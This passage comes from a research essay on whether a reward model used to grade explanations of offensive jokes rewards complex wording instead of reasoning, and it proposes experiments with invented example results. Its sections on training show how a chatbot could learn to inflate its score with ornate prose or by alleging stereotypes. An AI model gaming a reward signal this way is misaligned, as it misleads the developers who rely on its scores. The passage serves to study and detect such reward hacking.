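Perelman replies that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. But students can memorise rare words and learn to pad their paragraphs, and he thinks the detector would almost certainly miss their essays. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of words in an essay. It worked well on four tasks, but on the comparison task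 its values for real and BABEL essays overlapped considerably. A measure like this is another prox, and writers could adapt to it too.

Evidence that students adapt is less direct. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a mark higher than human graders did, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because they have students memorise long, well-constructed passages. A human grader may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Another explanation, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many mistakes with articles, so coaching may account for only part of the gap.

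A high e-rater score also isn't enough to get a high mark on a GRE essay, because ETS doesn't rely on this proxy alone. A person grades every essay too. If the two scores disagree, a second person grades the essay, and the final mark is the average of the two human scores.

### Language models as graders

Unlike e-rater, a language model processes the order and meaning of words, so nonsense shouldn't fool it as easily. In a 2001 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, people trying to trick e-rater could raise a score by repeating paragraphs. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model and found that duplicating responses lowered their scores by 0.24 standard deviations. Adding formulaic phrases raised scores by only 0.16 standard deviations.

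Style can still affect the grade. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to 180 student responses in mathematics, programming and essay writing. Altering the essays changed two language models' marks by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, even when the models were instructed to ignore style. The largest figures may exaggerate the practical effect, because the standard deviation is very small when a grader gives nearly everyone the same mark. Style made little difference in mathematics and programming, where the grader can check for a right answer. An explanation of an offensive joke, like an essay, is harder to check this way.

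Jadhav's changes made the writing less polished rather than making plain writing more sophisticated, and a model could penalise errors without rewarding long words. *JudgeProfile* (2026) covers complexity more directly, reporting how well dozens of attributes predict the preferences of language-model judges. Linguistic complexity predicts them with 63.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. That is close to depth (64.7%) and technicality (63.7%), and higher than verbosity (58.7%). But readability is also positively associated with preference (62.0%), although readable and complex prose are nearly opposites. Good answers may get high ratings on almost every attribute, so the figure for complexity doesn't show that using harder words would make a judge prefer an answer.

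Some developers have also put the old proxes back into essay grading, although a language model might have judged the argument without them. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) describes adding surface counts to the grading prompt because earlier research had found that they correlate at 0.6 or more with essay scores. These include the numbers of long words and unique words, and a count based on the Dale-Chall word list, which is related to the list of common words that Page used.

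### Training a chatbot on the score

A student has to guess what a scoring program rewards, whereas a chatbot in training gets a score for every answer it produces, often over many thousands of attempts. If long words raise the score even slightly, training can make them more common in its answers without anyone intending it.

At first, the score and the true quality usually rise together. If training continues for long enough, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. An invented example shows how this can happen even when the reward model fits its data almost perfectly. Let d be the difficulty of an explanation's wording, and suppose its true quality is

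quality = 4d − d²

A few technical terms make the explanation more precise, but too many make it unreadable. Suppose also that the texts used to train the reward model are spread evenly between d = 0 and d = 1. In that range the curve is nearly straight, and the best-fitting line is

score = 0.17 + 3d

Its correlation with quality is above 0.99 on those texts. The table shows what happens if training pushes the chatbot beyond them.

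| Difficulty | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.17 | −5 |

The chatbot's explanations improve up to a difficulty of 2. After that, every increase in the score makes them worse. Testing the reward model on more texts like its training data would never reveal the problem. E-rater made a similar error with BABEL's vocabulary, which was far outside the range of student writing.

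The score can mislead even if quality doesn't follow a curve. If complexity is only a proxy for naming the targeted group, harder words would raise the score without improving quality, and they would lower quality if they replaced useful content.

Developers usually limit these effects by subtracting a penalty when the chatbot moves away from its original behaviour. Consider a chatbot that writes the ornate version of some explanation 10% of the time and an equally good plain version 90% of the time. If the reward model scores the ornate version higher by Δ, and β is the strength of the penalty, fully optimised training changes the odds to

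new odds of ornate = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

Suppose Δ is 0.006, the very uncertain average from the ten sampled ArmoRM rewrites. The ornate version's share then rises from 10% to 17% with β = 0.01, to 69% with β = 0.002, and to 98% with β = 0.001. An advantage too small to matter in most single comparisons can therefore determine how a chatbot writes. A stronger penalty would prevent this but would also hold back real improvements, because it applies to every change in behaviour.

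Developers notice when answers get longer because words are easy to count, and ArmoRM's developers corrected its scores for verbosity before releasing it. A rise in reading difficulty is harder to interpret, because a chatbot that had learned to give better explanations might also use more technical terms. Developers would have to check whether the reasoning had improved as well.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 chatbots did better when asked for moderate complexity and verbosity than when asked for the maximum, which fits a curve like the one in the example. But those chatbots were trained to match a requested rating, with no reward for exceeding it. A chatbot rewarded for complexity itself could move much further from ordinary prose.

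HARM has only scored finished explanations, so its weights haven't been tested on text written to raise its score. Using long words might not be the easiest way to raise it. For the paracetamol joke, HARM scored the muddled explanation above the correct one. A chatbot trained on scores like these could learn to allege a stereotype whenever a post might contain one, whether or not the allegation made sense.

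### When a surface measure is good enough

A proxy can work well for years if writers don't adapt to it. E-rater's corrected correlation of 0.93 with human graders came from real student essays, and only about one in 4,800 of the exam essays that Cahill and colleagues checked looked like BABEL's output. A researcher who wants to rank thousands of existing explanations by likely quality could use a complexity score even if it didn't measure reasoning directly, provided it had predicted quality in similar texts.

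Good average accuracy can still hide errors that affect some writers more than others. According to research that Perelman cites, e-rater gave African American students lower scores on GRE essays than human graders did. He attributes this to verb forms that differ from standard English, which e-rater detects well. The features it measured matched writing quality less well for these students than for others, even though they weren't trying to game the program.

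It's also harder to be sure that a chatbot hasn't adapted its writing to the measure. Developers commonly train chatbots on preference scores before release, and if those scores favored sophisticated prose, the chatbot could already write that way in every explanation. HARM's comparisons avoid part of this problem because the same language model wrote all three tiers. Someone who used HARM to compare explanations from different chatbots wouldn't have that protection, since one of them might have learned a more ornate style in training.

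## How to test whether complexity stands for reasoning

A test of HARM could start with the existing data, then use new explanations whose wording and reasoning vary independently, and finally use HARM to choose among many candidate explanations. This proposal has no results yet, so the example outcomes are invented.

### Re-analyses of the existing data

Vecchi and colleagues have released SBIC-Explain, so other researchers could score its explanations with ArmoRM again and study the attribute scores directly.

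The most basic missing figure is how much the complexity score differs between tiers. HARM compares explanations of the same post, so researchers should report the difference within each pair. Suppose tier 3 scores 0.01 higher than tier 1 on average. If the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, tier 3 has the higher complexity score in 84% of pairs, and complexity alone could rank most pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the share falls to 58%, and a large weight on complexity would need some other explanation. Researchers should report the differences for both the raw and the verbosity-corrected scores, because tier 3 explanations are shorter than tier 1 explanations.

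Dividing every attribute score by the standard deviation of its within-pair differences and refitting the linear variant would make the weights comparable. Repeating the fit on random samples of posts would give each weight a margin of error. Each sample has to include all 12 of a post's explanations in SBIC-Explain or none of them, because explanations of the same post aren't independent.

Removing both complexity attributes and refitting would show whether they carry information that the other 17 lack. Removing any two attributes might reduce accuracy, so researchers would need to compare this loss with the losses from removing other pairs. The linear variant has only 21 parameters, so they could refit it without each of the 171 possible pairs. If removing the complexity attributes reduces accuracy less than removing most other pairs does, overlap with other scores probably inflated the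 complexity attributes' weights, as the artefact reading suggests. In the two-expert model, a loss of less than half a percentage point would mean little, because the ten best training settings differ by nearly that much.

Comparing HARM's weights across training tiers would also help. Vecchi and colleagues trained one version on tiers 1 and 2 and another on tiers 1 and 3, but they show the weights only for their best model. If complexity has a large standardised weight only in the version trained with tier 3, which is slightly harder to read than the other tiers, it helps to detect something that tier 3 adds. That could be harder wording, a named group or a better account of the joke, so the result wouldn't decide between the shortcut, stand-in and depth readings. A large weight in both versions would be more surprising, since tiers 1 and 2 are about equally hard to read. Complexity would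 then probably be helping to detect the verdict or correcting another score.

Researchers could also keep only pairs in which both explanations reach the same verdict, so that HARM can't use the verdict to rank them. A language model could label each verdict as offensive, harmless or unclear, with people checking a sample. If the verdicts differed in 40% of pairs and HARM ranked all of those correctly, its overall accuracy of 0.87 for tier 3 over tier 1 would imply an accuracy of 0.78 on the remaining pairs, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78 ≈ 0.87. Its 0.73 for tier 2 over tier 1 would imply only 0.55, barely better than guessing.

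Retraining HARM on the matching pairs would show whether complexity keeps its weight when HARM can't use the verdict to tell the two texts apart. However, a language model that gets only the text of a post is most likely to reach the recorded verdict in obvious cases, so this filter also shifts the mix of posts toward those cases. Comparing posts with similar offensiveness ratings would partly correct for this shift.

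These analyses could rule out some possible reasons for the weight, but they can't separate depth from difficult wording because SBIC-Explain has no ratings of depth. To separate them, researchers need explanations in which depth and difficult wording don't increase together.

### Four versions of each explanation

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle. For each question, it has a correct and an incorrect answer, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one separates a reward model's response to errors from its response to style. In one example, a version of URM (a reward model also compared in the HARM paper) gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66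 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

Reporting results separately for each combination of styles can reveal changes that an average hides. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used this benchmark to test a reward model before and after reweighting its training data to reduce stylistic bias. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct answer.

| Styles of the two answers | Before | After |
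|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Average | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The reweighting made the model much less responsive to style but no better at recognising errors when the styles matched. The average hardly changed.

The benchmark varies length and formatting, so a test of HARM would need its own texts. Each post would get four explanations, one for each combination of deep or shallow reasoning and plain or complex wording. All four would have the same length, give the same verdict and name the same group. Reber and colleagues similarly balanced helpfulness and complexity, with 1,287 HelpSteer answers for each combination, but those answers responded to different requests. Comparing explanations of the same post would prevent differences between posts from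 affecting the results.

Consider this mild post: "A woman on my street parked in only three tries today. Somebody call the newspapers." The four explanations could be:

| Reasoning | Plain wording | Complex wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | The post is rude to women. It treats three tries as news, which is funny only if most women need more. So the joke rests on the idea that women park badly. | The post disparages women. It portrays three attempts as newsworthy, which is amusing only if most women require additional attempts. Consequently, the humorous remark presupposes that women demonstrate inadequate proficiency at parking. |
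| Shallow | The post is rude to women. It makes fun of how women park, and that is never a nice thing to do. Jokes of this kind about women are always very unkind. | The post disparages women. It ridicules the manner in which women park, and such ridicule is invariably an objectionable practice. Humorous remarks of this particular variety concerning women are always extremely impolite. |

Every version has 32 words in three sentences and mentions women three times. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is 3.3 for both plain versions and 13.6 for both complex ones. The deep versions explain how the joke works, while the shallow ones only say what it is about and repeat that it is unkind. The explanations in the real test should be longer, since those in tier 3 average 100 words.

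To keep the content fixed, researchers could make separate lists of claims for the deep and the shallow explanation of each post, then have a language model write up each list in both styles. The same model would write all four versions, so its general writing tendencies should affect them about equally, as in double rewriting.

### Rating depth with a checklist

People's overall preferences are a poor measure of depth. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in comparisons of answers about clinical cases, preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. The winning answers were also systematically longer. Raters in the HARM test should therefore answer specific questions about each explanation:

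- Does it say what the post implies about the group?
- Does it point to the words in the post that imply this?
- Does it explain how those words imply it?
- Does it avoid claims that the post doesn't support?

Each "yes" earns a point. The deep explanations of the parking joke should get 4 points, and the shallow ones only 1, for a "yes" on the last question. A muddled explanation, like the one HARM preferred for the paracetamol joke, would lose points on the last two questions, even though it alleges a racial stereotype.

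Raters shouldn't know that the researchers are varying the wording, and each should see only one version per post. Because they would still see the long words, a separate group could rate a list of each explanation's claims, rewritten in uniform plain sentences by someone who doesn't know which condition the explanation came from. If the complex versions were rated higher than the plain ones in their original form but not as lists, the wording must have influenced the raters.

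A language model shouldn't do these ratings alone. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an ordinary model. The language-model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while that story received 55.2% of human votes. The judge's preferences partly tracked surface features. The human readers disagreed substantially with each other, apparently because they cared about different things. Several people should therefore rate each explanation of a post, and researchers should report agreement separately for each question.

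### What to estimate

Suppose HARM gave these average scores to the four versions:

| Reasoning | Plain wording | Complex wording | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| Shallow | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Effect of depth | 5 | 6 | |

The difference across each row is the effect of wording at fixed depth, and the difference down each column is the effect of depth at fixed wording. The interaction is the difference between the two wording effects, 3 − 2 = 1. In this example, complex wording adds slightly more to a deep explanation than to a shallow one.

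The most revealing comparison is between the deep plain version and the shallow complex one, because the first has deeper reasoning and the second has more complex wording. Here, the deep plain version scores 20 and the shallow complex one scores 17. HARM would be rewarding long words, but not enough to make up for missing reasoning.

People would then choose between the same versions without the checklist, and researchers would compare how often they chose the complex version with how often HARM scored it higher. If HARM scored it higher for 70% of posts but people chose it for only 40%, HARM would be overrating complex wording. If people also chose it for 70%, the effect of wording on the scores would match their preferences, but the scores would still be a poor measure of reasoning.

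Researchers should also record ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores for every version, because wording could change HARM's total through an attribute other than complexity. In the linear variant, the part of the total's change due to complexity is the change in the complexity score times its weight.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Points from complexity | Deep plain or shallow complex? |
|---|---|---|
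| Depth | More for both deep versions | Deep plain gets more |
| Shortcut | More for both complex versions | Shallow complex gets more |
| Stand-in (named group) | Equal for all four, because all name women | No difference |
| Artefact | Little difference, or other attributes cancel it | No clear prediction |

HARM might fit more than one row. For example, the complexity score could respond to both wording and depth, and the sizes of the two effects would show which affects it more.

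Equal points for all four versions would be consistent with the stand-in reading but wouldn't confirm it. To test it, researchers would need to vary the named group separately. In the parking example, replacing "women" with "people" removes the group without changing the number of words or syllables. Replacing it with "Christians" also keeps both counts but names a group unrelated to the post. If the complexity score responds to any named group, the versions with "women" and "Christians" should get the same number of points from complexity, and the version with "people" should get fewer. If HARM rewards only accurate explanations, the total should be lower for "Christians" than for "women".

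The shallow versions suit this test better, because removing the group from a deep explanation also removes part of its reasoning.

The rewrites that Vecchi and colleagues made by hand can't replace this test because they changed too much at once. One explanation concerned a joke about an Ethiopian athlete. The rewrite mentioned nationality in general instead of Ethiopians, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.078 to 0.122. But the rewrite also changed the verdict on the post from "is considered offensive" to the softer "may be interpreted as offensive", which could account for some of the rise.

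### How many pairs the test needs

If wording made no difference, people would choose the complex version about 50% of the time. The number of pairs needed to detect a different rate, p, is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rate of 55%, the result is

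(0.98 + 0.418)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

| True rate of choosing the complex version | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs for each feature. That is enough to detect a strong preference, but probably too few to detect a split of 55% to 45%.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Three people's judgements of the same pair therefore don't count as three pairs, and neither do three language models' explanations of the same post. The simplest solution is to use 780 posts, with one set of four versions for each.

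The test needs five comparisons: plain against complex wording at each depth, deep against shallow versions at each wording, and the deep plain version against the shallow complex one. With one judgement per comparison, people would make 3,900 choices. Vecchi and colleagues kept only 57% of their annotations after quality checks, so researchers should plan to collect about 6,800. At the $0.15 per task that Vecchi and colleagues paid, this would cost about $1,000, plus the cost of the checklist ratings.

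With five comparisons, the risk of at least one false alarm is higher than 5%. Limiting the risk to 1% for each comparison would keep the overall risk within 5% but require about 1,170 posts. Testing the interaction takes even more data. Detecting a difference between a 55% preference for complex wording in deep explanations and a 50% preference in shallow ones takes about 1,560 pairs of each kind if the two groups are independent. HARM can score all the versions cheaply, so the main constraint would be the cost of human judgements.

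### Choosing the best of many explanations

A small effect of wording in single comparisons can grow when a system searches for high scores. To measure this over-optimisation without training a chatbot, researchers could have a language model write 64 explanations of each post and use HARM to pick the best. The prompt should state whether the post is offensive, as in tier 2, so that HARM can't do well just by picking explanations with the right verdict.

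HARM would choose from groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. People would then apply the depth checklist to the chosen explanations without knowing the size of the group, and researchers would calculate the Flesch-Kincaid grades. Suppose HARM's score has a correlation of 0.3 with depth and 0.6 with difficult wording. If all three follow a joint normal distribution, the chosen explanations should exceed the average by these numbers of standard deviations:

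| Candidates | HARM score | Depth | Difficult wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

In this example, selection improves the reasoning, but it increases the difficulty of the prose twice as fast. If reasoning depth stopped rising or fell as the groups grew, HARM's score would no longer be reliable under that much selection.

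To test whether the complexity attributes caused a rise in difficulty, researchers could retrain HARM without them and repeat the selection on the same candidates. If the full version picked deeper explanations than the retrained one, complexity would be contributing useful information about reasoning. If it picked explanations that were harder to read but no deeper, that would support the shortcut interpretation.

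The test covers only explanations that the language model happens to write, so some candidates should come from a model told to use long words and technical terms.

### Weak points

Rewriting a text in complex language can add content, as in the exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues. People who don't know the purpose of the test should therefore list the claims in every version, and researchers should discard any set whose plain and complex versions make different claims. This could eliminate many sets. For the chat questions in their benchmark, Liu and colleagues had people check that the correct answers were correct and the planted errors were present, and they kept 183 of the 519 questions. If researchers discarded sets of explanations at the same rate, they would need to start with about 2,200 posts to end up with 780.

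Explanations with the same number of words can still differ in length. The complex explanations of the parking joke have 68 syllables, compared with 40 in the plain ones, and ArmoRM would probably split them into more tokens. Researchers should check whether ArmoRM's verbosity score changes between the plain and complex versions, and match some of the sets by tokens instead of words.

Style can affect annotators' judgments even when the questions are specific. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers wrongly saw less repetition in answers with more complex language. They suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and training for knowledgeable annotators, but expect these to solve only part of the problem. As an attention check, they also included answers to the wrong request, which crowdworkers rated lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. The HARM test could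 similarly include explanations of a different post, which should lose points on the checklist however well they are written.

The four versions are also less natural than the explanations HARM learned from. Deep reasoning in very simple words and shallow reasoning in academic prose may be rare in SBIC-Explain, so HARM's scores for them could be unreliable. The test needs these combinations because the effects of wording and depth can't be separated in ordinary explanations. The selection test partly makes up for the less natural versions because its candidates are ordinary explanations written by a language model.

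Some posts don't allow all four versions. If a joke refers to blood libel, a plain explanation must spell out the accusation, which takes more words, or leave it vague, which loses information. Researchers should analyse these posts separately, comparing an explanation that uses the term with one that defines it in plain words and one that only mentions an offensive stereotype. Leaving these posts out would limit the test to needlessly complex wording. HARM could then seem to have no good reason to reward complexity, even if technical terms often make explanations more precise.
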